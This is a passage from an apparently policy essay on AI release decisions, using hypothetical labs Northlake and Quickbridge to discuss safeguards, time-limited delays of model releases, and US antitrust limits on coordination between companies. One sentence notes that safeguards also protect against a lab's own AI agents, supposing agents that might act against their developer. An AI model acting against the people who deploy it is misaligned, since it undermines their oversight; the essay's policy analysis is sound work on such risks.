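More worryingly, Northlake could use other people's weakness as an excuse. If it is allowed to consider Quickbridge's poor safeguards, it can argue that its own make little difference. OpenAI's policy limits this by requiring the company to stay safer than its rival, and Anthropic's by requiring extra approval. A stricter rule would let other people's weakness add to Northlake's duties but never reduce them. Northlake would then have to keep its safeguards in November, even though attackers could download a similar model. Some of those safeguards might not protect anyone from misuse, but they would still protect against Northlake's own agents and would already be in place for the next, more capable model.

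Under a common standard with no time limit, the least careful company could hold everyone back forever. A delay should therefore expire on a fixed date unless an outside body finds that it is still useful. Northlake might wait two months while the hospital used the time to strengthen its defenses, and then continue unless the body renewed the delay. Quickbridge could wait for the delay to run out, so governments would also need a way to pressure it, such as restricting its access to customers or chips. The date comparison is less vulnerable to this problem, because a well-defended hospital can pass even if Quickbridge never improves.

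Competition law is an obstacle to some of these plans. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Two AI companies that privately agreed to delay their models could face a similar challenge.

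Northlake can publish a statement, warn hospitals or delay its own model without an agreement. If a legislature imposes a common standard or a pace limit, companies that follow it are obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another. Companies that want to coordinate sooner could ask the US Justice Department whether it intends to challenge their plan. A plan to share safety methods would be less likely to be challenged than a plan to agree on release dates.
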